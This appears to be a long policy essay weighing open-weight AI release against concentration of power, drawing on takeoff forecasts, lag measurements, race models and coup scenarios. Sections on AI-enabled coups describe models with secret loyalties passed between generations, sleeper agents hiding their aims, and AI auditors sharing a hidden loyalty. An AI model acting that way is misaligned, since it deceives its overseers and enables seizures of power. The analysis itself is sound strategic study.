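When Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others launched OpenAI in December 2015, they planned to share its work with everyone. Altman argued that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor, but nothing could counteract a single AI far more powerful than the rest. Scott Alexander replied within days on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015).

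Alexander thought open release made most sense if AI improved slowly. Many groups would then have systems of similar ability and time to adjust them, so the main worry would be who controlled them. He feared a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from well below human ability to far above it in perhaps a month. In that case, soon after the first useful AI appeared, nobody would control the AIs at all, so giving everyone a copy would not help.

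He thought openness would also do harm. He imagined a race between Dr Good, who tests an AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr Good has time for the tests only with a head start. If Dr Good's team publishes its designs before testing is finished, Dr Amoral can download them and switch the system on, so the most careless developer sets the pace for everyone.

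Alexander treated concentrated power as a much smaller danger than extinction. He expected the government to break up any company that grew too strong, unless the company's AI improved too fast for the government to react. In that case, he reasoned, publishing the research would help dangerous people too. He did not consider what would happen if the government itself controlled the leading AI. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship would be nearly as bad as extinction could accept his account of takeoff and still reject his conclusion.

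About two weeks later, Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, sent Musk a link to the essay. Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) reproduces the exchange from court documents. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, restated the argument for Musk on 2 January 2016. He wrote that if a hard takeoff occurs, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with an "overwhelming amount of hardware" to build unsafe AI. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to advanced AI, but that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) quoted the exchange as evidence that Musk had never expected it to publish its most advanced AI.

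Sutskever's version requires hardware as well as bad intentions, which excludes most careless people. Bill Hibbard, who campaigned for transparency in AI, also expected the first human-level AI to need large-scale computing (*A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). He was more worried about large projects run in secret.

The discussion in 2015 and 2016 was mostly about published research. Someone who downloads a model's weights can skip the training that a reader of a paper would still have to do. If a takeoff is possible, the argument for limiting release is therefore stronger for weights than for research papers.

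### How AI speeds up AI research

AI could cause such a takeoff by doing AI research. A company trains a model that can write code and run experiments, then runs many copies of it. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a non-profit research organisation, says in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that perhaps only a few dozen top researchers drive today's biggest innovations, but a company could run thousands or millions of copies of an AI that matched them. The copies find improvements, such as a training method that needs less computing power for the same performance, so the next model arrives sooner and does a larger share of the research on the one after it.

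This feedback loop could accelerate or fade. Each improvement makes the AI researchers more productive, but later improvements take more work because the easiest come first. Forethought describes this balance with r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles. Suppose computing power stays fixed, the AI researchers improve in step with the software, and the first doubling takes six months. If r is 1.2, the next doubling takes about 5.3 months, and each one after that is shorter than the last. If r is 0.8, the next doubling takes about 7.1 months, and progress keeps slowing.

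Forethought's median estimate of r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought puts the chance that progress would accelerate, at least initially, at about 60%. It expects a one-off jump first, when AI takes over the research, that would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. This jump matters even if the feedback loop then fades. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* credits Greenblatt with the point that automating AI research would speed up progress even without a runaway.

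Work that AI cannot do limits how much it can speed up research. According to Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, how much AI accelerates a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. If AI can instantly do eight weeks' worth of the work in a ten-week project, the project still takes two weeks, so it can go at most five times as fast however good AI becomes at those tasks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still much worse at choosing goals. Experiments also need chips, and extra AI researchers add little if they have to wait for chips to become available.

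In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam argues that current data suggest the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same. Forethought's median estimate is much higher, slightly above the level at which the loop sustains itself. Neither estimate is a secure basis for a policy that depends on a takeoff happening or not happening.

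### How much faster progress has become

The best measurement is still METR's estimate, based on 11 weeks inside Anthropic, that the company's progress has roughly doubled in speed since October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the share of the company's research that Claude did from start to finish, with people supervising, rose from almost none in early 2026 to about a quarter by August.

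The estimate could be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a later speed-up look larger. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks part of the rise came from one much bigger training run, which would leave a speed-up of about 1.4 times. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR relied mainly on other evidence. Outsiders can't check that evidence because Anthropic removed most of it from the public report.

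Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal polls described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of its best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence, and METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing. But both figures could be right, because a team that works 12 times as fast on 55% of its tasks, and at the old speed on the rest, finishes about twice as fast overall.

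Other data are mixed. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A new technique can therefore speed up progress even if AI does none of the research. In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* used data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest, and that the difference is growing. This is compatible with METR's result, which concerns well-specified tasks, but gives reason to doubt that the whole research process has doubled in speed.

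Anthropic now seems to accept METR's conclusion. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic says in its latest filing for its stock market launch that it has crossed its own threshold of two years of progress in one. But the speed-up looks smaller when Anthropic's models are compared with other companies' models, and METR suggests that Anthropic may partly have been catching up. A doubled pace at one company doesn't show that the leader is pulling away from everyone else.

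### Six months of lag, measured in points

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently been rising by about 14 points a year, so a model that is six months behind trails by 7 points. Suppose the leader's progress becomes five times as fast, or 70 points a year, while everyone else continues at 14. Over the next six months, the leader gains 35 points and the others gain 7, so the gap becomes

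7 + 35 − 7 = 35 points.

The others have just reached the level the leader had when it sped up, so they are still six months behind. But at their own pace, they would need two and a half years to reach the leader's current level.

What happens next depends on whether the others can speed up too.

| What the others do | Gap after 6 months | Gap after 12 months | Lag after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
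| Continue at the old pace | 35 points | 63 points | about 11 months |
| Match each of the leader's advances six months later | 35 points | 35 points | 6 months |
| Speed up fivefold at the same time as the leader | 7 points | 7 points | about 5 weeks |

Many developers reproduced reasoning models within a few months, sometimes for less than $5,000, according to a commenter on *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” …*, a 2025 forum post criticising forecasts that leave out open models. Copying the leading developer might be harder if its advantage came from running a private model on a huge number of chips, because there would be no single technique to copy.

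The calculation assumes that the leader speeds up overnight and then holds the new pace for a year. It also assumes that a point represents the same gain in ability at every level, and that nobody steals or distills the leader's model. The fivefold figure is an illustration, well above METR's estimate for Anthropic and below Forethought's median for fully automated research. If the leader's pace only doubled and nothing else changed, the gap after six months would be 14 points.

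The gap between open and closed models may also be larger than public scores suggest, because comparing the best open model with the best model on sale leaves out unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that METR's analysis included three unreleased Anthropic models trained between July and October.

### If progress stays slow

If the best closed models improve by 14 points a year and open models lag six months behind, a ministry that loses access to the best closed model can switch to an open one that is 7 points weaker. Six months later, it can probably download one as good as the model it lost. A closed supplier therefore has little power over the ministry. Defenders also have time to adapt, since a software company can find and fix the flaws that one generation of models exposes before a much stronger generation arrives.

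But slow progress also makes open release less necessary. If nobody can pull far ahead, rivals and regulators have time to restrain a dominant company. Alexander's example was Microsoft, which many people expected to take over the internet before Apple and Google outcompeted it. When progress is slow, a government could delay a risky release for a year without giving the leader a decisive advantage. The Microsoft example is less reassuring if the leader is a state, or a company that the state protects from competition.

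Some releases are still dangerous when progress is slow. *It Is Untenable* points out that a slowdown could lengthen the period when people can download models that help them make biological weapons but nobody has AI powerful enough to stop them. The danger in that period depends on whether governments use the time to build defences that don't require better AI, such as DNA screening and stockpiles of protective equipment.

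### If progress becomes fast

The faster AI progresses, the sooner a released model stops being a good substitute for the best one. If the frontier advances 14 points a year, a model that matches it at release falls 7 points behind in six months. At 70 points a year, that takes about five weeks. To keep everyone within 7 points of the frontier, developers would then have to publish a new frontier model every five weeks, which would leave very little time to test each one or give defenders a head start.

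Supporters of release can reply that fast progress makes a check on the leader more urgent, and that an old model doesn't lose its abilities. An old model does remain useful for tasks with a fixed level of difficulty, such as analysing leaked documents, but it gives its users little protection if the leader attacks them with a newer model.

Open release would be a better check on concentrated power if it came before the leader sped up, because other organisations would then start closer to the frontier and might be able to speed up too. Once the leader is far ahead, only the leader can publish a model that would restore the balance, and it has the least reason to do so. Slowing frontier development, as Amodei has urged, would also keep released models useful for longer.

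### Releasing a model that can do AI research

The greatest danger comes from releasing a model that can speed up AI research. Greenblatt thinks open release probably becomes harmful at about this point. Any organisation with enough chips could run copies of the model as researchers and start its own feedback loop. The developer of a closed model can pause the loop when something goes wrong, but after an open release, a pause works only if everyone with enough hardware also pauses. Suppose eight organisations could run such a loop, and each independently has a 90% chance of waiting until its safety tests are complete. The chance that all eight wait is about 43%.

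Anthropic applied similar reasoning to the redactions in METR's report. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish defended them partly by arguing that revealing what drives the speed-up could give others a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. If publishing information about the loop is dangerous, releasing the model that performs it is probably more dangerous. But McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets.

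Hardware limits how many organisations could use such a release, since a serious research programme would need chips both to run many copies of the model and to carry out experiments. A newcomer that started with the leader's model would still need as much computing power as the leader to keep up.

The argument for keeping the weights private also depends on the leader being careful. If Dr Amoral is ahead, secrecy leads to no extra safety testing and leaves him as the only one with the loop. Alexander himself feared in 2015 that the leading teams were already too rushed to be careful. A government that limits the release of such models therefore needs a way to make the leader use the extra time for safety.

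A rule that allowed open release only while progress was slow would depend on measurements of how fast the leading company is progressing, which outsiders can make only with that company's cooperation. In August, Anthropic reported that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, but METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers, according to 80,000 Hours.

### The dispute over AI 2027

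*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes what very fast progress might look like. Its *Takeoff Forecast* estimates that AI research would run 25 times as fast once AI could do the best human researchers' work more quickly and cheaply, 250 times as fast with AI researchers far better than any human, and 2,000 times as fast with superintelligence. At 25 times the normal speed, a six-month lag would amount to twelve and a half years of ordinary progress.

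*It Is Untenable* objects that the scenario mentions open source only once, in passing, although companies such as Meta and DeepSeek were already publishing strong models. In the scenario, a closed model in February 2028 can produce plans for an organism that would probably destroy the biosphere. The critic argues that if open models stay a year behind, anyone could download a model with that ability by February 2029, and that the scenario never explains why this would not be a disaster.

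Kokotajlo replied in the comments that open models would not be good enough to make a pandemic virus on their own before 2028, and that few groups want to make one. He thought a minor laboratory might then release something as good as the best model of early 2027, but that by that time superintelligent AIs working for the government would probably find and stop any terrorists who used it. He wrote that during an intelligence explosion a year is so long "that it means irrelevance". He was not confident about this, and agreed that it depends on how fast the takeoff is.

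In *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* (February 2026), the critic responded that Kokotajlo's answer assumes something close to global surveillance, backed by military force, within about two years. The critic argues that no country could realistically impose this alone, and that the dangerous abilities are arriving before any AI that could protect people from them.

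Each side's argument depends on a different pace of progress. At the doubling METR measured, a model one year behind the leader trails by two years of ordinary progress, and it can still do a lot of damage. At 25 times the ordinary pace, Kokotajlo is probably right that the leader could overpower anyone using an open model. But he also thought that in the scenario's darker ending, the leading side would realistically launch first strikes on rivals that seemed threatening, including other companies. A leader able to do that would already have the kind of power that open release is meant to prevent, and a year-old model would do little to restrain it.

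## How the number of organisations in control changes the trade-off

A leader would find it much harder to overpower everyone else if several other organisations had AI of similar strength. But each of those organisations could cause a disaster by itself, and competition might push all of them to take less care over safety. Open release increases the number of people and organisations with strong AI, so its effect depends partly on how many already have it.

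### Coups without supporters

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a country. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders, resign or strike. Forethought argues that mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A plotter with enough AI-controlled robots would not have to persuade any soldiers. Once in power, the plotter could ignore a general strike if AI could do the strikers' jobs, and could replace the allies who had helped.

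The plotter would not need to control a fully automated army. Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening.

The argument is about AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. In April 2025, Forethought considered AI far from that level. The argument relies on reasoning and hypothetical scenarios because no coup using such AI has happened. It also depends heavily on how far armies let machines replace soldiers, which is hard to predict.

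### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

One of the three risk factors Forethought identifies is singular loyalty, in which AI systems openly obey one leader above all else. In one of its scenarios, an army rushes to buy robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The robots will then obey some illegal orders from the head of state.

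AI systems have a secret loyalty when they appear to serve an institution but work for someone else. A chief executive whose AI does the company's research could tell it to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. Each generation could pass the loyalty to its successor until one was running military systems. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them, though in 2025 Forethought considered such deception basic and easy to discover.

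Exclusive access lets a few people use abilities nobody else has. They could hack an army's autonomous weapons or secretly build their own. They could also hide a secret loyalty in an AI model more easily, because auditors with weaker AI might not find it.

Publishing weights directly reduces exclusive access, since outsiders get the same model. It helps less with secret loyalties. Outsiders can examine a published model for them, but Forethought thinks auditors also need the training data and ideally the code, which most open releases leave out. Open release could even make singular loyalty easier to arrange, because a president can have a downloaded copy trained to obey the president alone, without the contractual limits a company can set when it rents its model to a government.

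### Why one project is more dangerous than several

Forethought argues that if a single project had much stronger AI than anyone else, nobody outside it could reliably check its systems for secret loyalties. The project's own audits would be unreliable too, because the AI doing them might share the loyalty. With several projects of similar ability, an army could use one developer's AI to monitor another's. Competition also gives developers a reason to sell their best models, whereas a sole project could keep them to itself. If every ministry and military unit used the same supplier, one hidden flaw would affect them all.

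Forethought expects the number of leading projects to shrink as training costs rise and AI speeds up research at whichever company automates it first. A government might also merge the projects to keep them secure. So far, costs have not reduced the field to one or two companies.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one Western project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most tasks) with several. A single project would end the race between Western companies and might have better security. But China might respond by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal the weights. Regulators could slow a race between companies without merging their projects, and companies sometimes compete to look safer.

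The note tentatively concludes that a single project would probably be harmful overall, because it would concentrate so much power. The project's designers could let many companies sell access to its models, but they could also withdraw that permission later. Competing companies have a more dependable reason to share access, because they have to keep selling it to survive.

### How access narrows inside a company

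Even if several companies develop AI, few people may control it. At present, many employees of a leading developer can use its newest models with few safeguards, and the public gets a restricted version some months later. Forethought expects access within companies to narrow, possibly to senior leaders alone, for two reasons. First, as models become more dangerous, companies will let fewer employees use them freely, but a chief executive may still be able to demand unrestricted and unmonitored access. Second, once AI can do the research, as it has begun to at Anthropic, a company may no longer need the researchers who use the best models today.

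Five companies run in this way would put the strongest AI in the hands of perhaps five executives, along with any official who could demand access from all of them. The executives could restrain one another, but there would also be more people who might try to seize power. Suppose the head of a sole project has a 10% chance of attempting a coup, and half of such attempts would succeed. The chance of a successful coup is then 5%. With five companies and the same 10% chance for each leader, the chance of at least one attempt is 41%. Five companies are therefore safer than one only if rivals cut each attempt's chance of success from 50% to about 10% or less. Rivals might well do that if they noticed an attempt in time, but the plotters would try to hide it from them.

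Publishing models narrows the gap between these leaders and everyone else but does not close it. The newest internal models would be the most useful in a coup, and an executive planning one would not release them.

### Did restricted access to Mythos count?

In *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, Romero (2026) agreed with critics that Anthropic was centralising AI by giving Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, but thought nobody should have expected it to sell such a model to the public. He predicted that only three to five developers, all American, would be able to build a similar system in the following months.

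Most governments also lacked access. According to To Vima's *Τι είναι και τι θέλει το Mythos;* (2026), the United States and Britain were the only states with access in late April. China and Russia had none, and European Commission officials had met Anthropic at least three times without reaching a deal. Anthropic was therefore deciding which governments could use the model to find flaws in their own systems. To Vima also cites a Bloomberg report that a small group of unauthorised users seemed to have got in, which suggests that Anthropic's control over access was imperfect.

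This was a mild form of exclusive access. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which are powerful enough to object if Anthropic misuses the model. The model's unusual strength was in hacking, and AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended systems. There was no largely automated army for anyone to hijack. The advantage lasted only about four months, until people could download GLM-5.3.

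The release of Fable 5 in June shows how exclusive access can continue after a model goes on sale. Romero's post *Kayfable* (2026) explains that Anthropic sent requests about cybersecurity, biology, distillation and AI research to a weaker model. The public got most of the new model's abilities, but not the ones that worry Forethought most. Anthropic had good safety reasons for this, but if it does the same with models capable enough to help someone seize power, the public will have to trust the people who keep full access.

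### The race model

More developers could also make the race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race mathematically, with *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

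Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. At equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own safety level, the gain and the loss are equal:

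*s* × *e* / µ = 1 / *n*, so *s* = µ / (*e* × *n*),

with a maximum of 1. If µ and *e* are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks.

The results change when teams know more. The table gives the chance of disaster from the model's formulas when *e* is 0.5.

| What each team knows | µ | Two teams | Five teams |
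|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own capability | 3 | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| Only its own capability | 6 | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Every team's capability | 3 | 15.7% | 33.5% |
| Every team's capability | 6 | 8.1% | 18.7% |

Extra teams make the race safer only in the second row. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, but when skill matters a lot, a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. If teams know one another's capabilities, extra teams always add danger, because the leader is more likely to have a close rival and cut safety to stay ahead. Developers now publish benchmark scores, so the last two rows are probably more realistic, although companies can still hide unreleased models.

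This result conflicts with Forethought's advice that companies should reveal what their models can do so that others can notice a possible coup, because that disclosure could also make the race more dangerous.

The model shows that extra competition has a downside, but it can't show whether one team is better than five overall. It counts any working AI as a success, even if the winner uses it to rule everyone else. Five teams are better only if the reduction in concentration risk outweighs the downside of competition.

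### Bostrom on openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the race model, applied similar reasoning to openness in 2017. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* is mainly about publishing research and source code. If everyone has the same algorithms, he argues, developers differ mainly in their hardware and data, so more of them can work close to the frontier. A small group is then less likely to monopolise AI, but the race is also closer, and the leader has less room to slow down for safety.

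Publishing weights should have a similar effect if other developers can use the model to build their own. In the race model, smaller differences between teams correspond to a lower µ. With five teams that know only their own capabilities, lowering µ from 6 to 3 raises the danger from 0.5% to 16.7%, even though the number of teams stays the same.

Openness could also make the race less hostile. Bostrom suggests that developers will feel less pressure to rush if they expect to share the benefits even when they lose. When no team knows any capabilities, µ is 1 and there are five teams, halving the hostility *e* from 1 to 0.5 cuts the danger from 80% to 60%. But a developer that can stop publishing at any time has made only a weak promise to share. Bostrom points out that keeping the option to close later undermines one of the main reasons for being open.

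He also thinks openness could help a small group build advanced AI first if progress depends more on ideas than on hardware. Suppose that building advanced AI takes three key ideas, and that a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each one, while a team of ten has a 65% chance. If everyone works in secret, the team has a 27.6% chance of finding all three and the lone researcher has a 0.1% chance, so the team is 276 times as likely to succeed. If the first two ideas are public, the team is only about 6.5 times as likely to find the third. The lone researcher might then be the one who gains exclusive access to advanced AI.

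Bostrom tentatively concludes that closer competition is probably bad for humanity's long-term survival. He views it more favourably from the point of view of people alive today, who would gain far more from a guaranteed small share of AI's benefits than from a small chance of a huge share.

### Adding up many small risks

Suppose each organisation with powerful AI has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does so is

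1 − 0.99ⁿ

for *n* organisations. That comes to 1% for one organisation, 4.9% for five and 63% for a hundred.

This calculation counts only disasters, so a monopoly looks best. Suppose the chance that someone uses AI to seize power is 10% with one organisation, 2% with five and close to zero with a hundred. The chance of a disaster or a seizure of power is then about 11% with one, 7% with five and 63% with a hundred. These numbers are invented, but they show how a handful of organisations could be safer than either extreme.

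The formula also assumes that nobody can stop anyone else. Suppose that whenever one organisation is about to cause a disaster, each of the others has an independent 5% chance of preventing it. The chance of disaster is then 4.0% with five organisations and 7.3% with twenty, but only 0.6% with a hundred, because there are so many defenders. This is roughly what supporters of wide distribution, such as Baker, hope for. But if nobody can stop the disaster once it starts, the figure for a hundred organisations goes back to 63%.

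Organisations that copy one another are not independent either. If a hundred of them run the same model, and it has a 1% chance of containing a fatal flaw, the total chance of a disaster from that flaw is 1%. But all hundred copies could fail together, leaving no sound system to contain the damage. Bostrom warns that openness makes such shared failures more likely. He adds that a balance between many AIs might not protect people at all, just as competition among modern humans did little for the other human species they lived beside.

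*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when each member of a group can take an action alone, the action is taken more often than is best, even if all of them want to do good. Publishing a model's weights is a clear case, because one release is enough to make them public. If twenty developers hold the same dangerous model and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes it is 64%.

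Bostrom and colleagues propose a norm that discourages people from acting alone in such cases. According to *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, they concede that the historical record does not support this norm. Acting alone can also protect people from concentrated power. If four companies agree to withhold a useful model from the public for their own benefit, a fifth can break the agreement by releasing its own.

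### One company, one state, a few companies or everyone

A single company with the strongest AI would still have to obey its government at first. But Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that in a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. Keeping everyone else's models closed concentrates power most when one company leads, because a published model might be the only alternative to the company's own.

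A single government project would combine the best AI with an army, police and the power to make laws. It would also remove the companies that can now refuse government demands. To Vima reports that the US war secretary, Pete Hegseth, repeatedly pressed Anthropic to lift its restrictions on military use and told federal agencies to stop using Claude. A president who owned the only project would not have needed a company's agreement. Such a project could probably guard its weights better than a company could, but good security would also protect whoever had taken control of it.

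Control by a few companies seems safer than either extreme, provided the companies are really independent of each other. They can inspect each other's work, hire each other's whistleblowers and sell to each other's dissatisfied customers. But they may have the same investors, cloud suppliers and government. Amazon, for example, invested in Anthropic, competed with it and was one of its Mythos partners. According to *Kayfable*, Amazon's chief executive also brought the Fable 5 jailbreak to the US government the day before the shutdown.

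Rival states can keep one another from dominating the world, but this does little to protect their own citizens, because a coup could still succeed inside either state. Forethought fears that whoever seized the leading state could then control the rest of the world. The states are also likely to be hostile to each other, so this may be the most dangerous kind of race. If one state's companies publish a strong model, the other state gets it too, which reduces the danger that one state will dominate but makes the race closer.

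Wide diffusion protects people best from a monopoly and least from attacks that nobody can stop. A published model that could help make a biological weapon might reach thousands of people who can afford to run it, and each adds to the risk of misuse. Far fewer of them could restrain a leading developer, because that takes large amounts of hardware and a model close to the frontier. Going from one organisation with frontier AI to five therefore protects people from concentrated power much more than going from five to a thousand, while the second step adds most of the misuse risk. A limit on releasing the most dangerous models adds relatively little to the risk of concentrated power when several independent organisations already have frontier AI, but when only one has it, the limit could remove the best chance of creating a second.

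## How the size of the leader's advantage changes the trade-off

Several organisations can restrain one another only if their AI is roughly similar in strength. If one is far enough ahead, the number of others hardly matters. But a developer that is well ahead also has time to stop and test its models. Whether it is good for an open release to narrow the lead therefore depends on how large the lead is and who holds it.

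### How to measure a lead

Public scores give a rough measure of a developer's lead. In late May 2026, Epoch AI's data gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro 159.4 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 151.6. Among these models, OpenAI's led its nearest closed rival by about 3 points and the open-weight model by about 8. The frontier had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a 3-point lead equals two to three months of progress, and it is smaller than the uncertainty in either company's score.

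Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, but six months seems a better guide. For each day in that period, it found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag rose to six months when the open model's best-estimate score had to be higher than the closed model's. That is closer to the lag implied by the average gap of 8 points, which would take nearly seven months to cover at 14 points a year.

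Public comparisons also understate the lag because closed developers do not always release their best models. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, uses it internally for three months and starts selling it in April. An open model that matches it in July appears to be three months behind but is six months behind, and by then the company may have a better model.

Open models also tend to lag further behind closed models on tests their developers cannot see. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that compares results on 17 benchmarks, estimates the lag at roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models may tune them more aggressively to the public tests.

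### The lag from 2024 to late 2026

Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla's finding that closed models led open ones by 8 percentage points across leading benchmarks in January 2024. The gap was close to zero by February 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and later widened to 3.3 points.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, instead measures the gap in days, from when a closed model on the market first reached a given score to when an open model with that score became available. By this measure, R1 was 130 days behind at release, even though the gap Mozilla measured in points had almost vanished. Scores can also overstate a model's usefulness. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas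 Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue.

Other estimates cover particular abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measure the gap in hacking ability. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate, based on METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

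| What the estimate covers | Date | Open-weight lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| Hacking | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months | Tom's Hardware |
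| Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| General ability | 3 December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |

A single figure can hide how much a model's gap with the leaders varies by task. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* acknowledges that Kimi K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. In tests of office work by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, it scored 1,543, between Fable 5 at 1,574 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,501. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that it also ranked first in a comparison of website code. But it solved only about 39% of the hardest FrontierMath problems, while some closed models solved close to 90%.

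Raschka puts Kimi K3 95 days behind the frontier when its weights were released, while Zvi guessed six months. Zvi thought Moonshot, the model's developer, was closer to the frontier in post-training, which refines a model for particular tasks, than in pretraining, which builds its basic abilities. He also warned that "the months are denser now", meaning each month of lag covers more progress than it used to.

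Moonshot published the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November. On Raschka's measure, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. The lag grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model, so by 3 December it was 93 days. By then Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, which scored 368 on the index Raschka uses, compared with 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The gap looks wider on Artificial Analysis's main index. In September, Mozilla found the best open model three points behind the leader. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reported 65 points for Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a gap of 18 points. The gaps are not comparable because Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in between, but closed models had also improved considerably.

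These lags apply to people who can use the largest open models, usually through a hosting company. In Mozilla's September data, the best open model that fitted on one server was 10 points below the top score, and the best that fitted on a single chip was 23 points below. Someone who needs complete independence from hosts is therefore much further behind than someone who can use one.

### Distillation and computing power

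Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) identifies computing power as the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as the Chinese developers Z.AI and MiniMax combined. A company with less computing power can invent better methods, copy the leader's methods or train on the outputs of the leader's models, which is called distillation. The leader can also invent methods and copy them from others, so only distillation clearly helps the company with less computing power more than it helps the leader.

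Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can cut the computing power a developer needs several-fold. If it cut that requirement to a third, a tenfold disadvantage in computing power would shrink to a little over threefold. Distillation doesn't take much data either. Researchers can distill DeepSeek's R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

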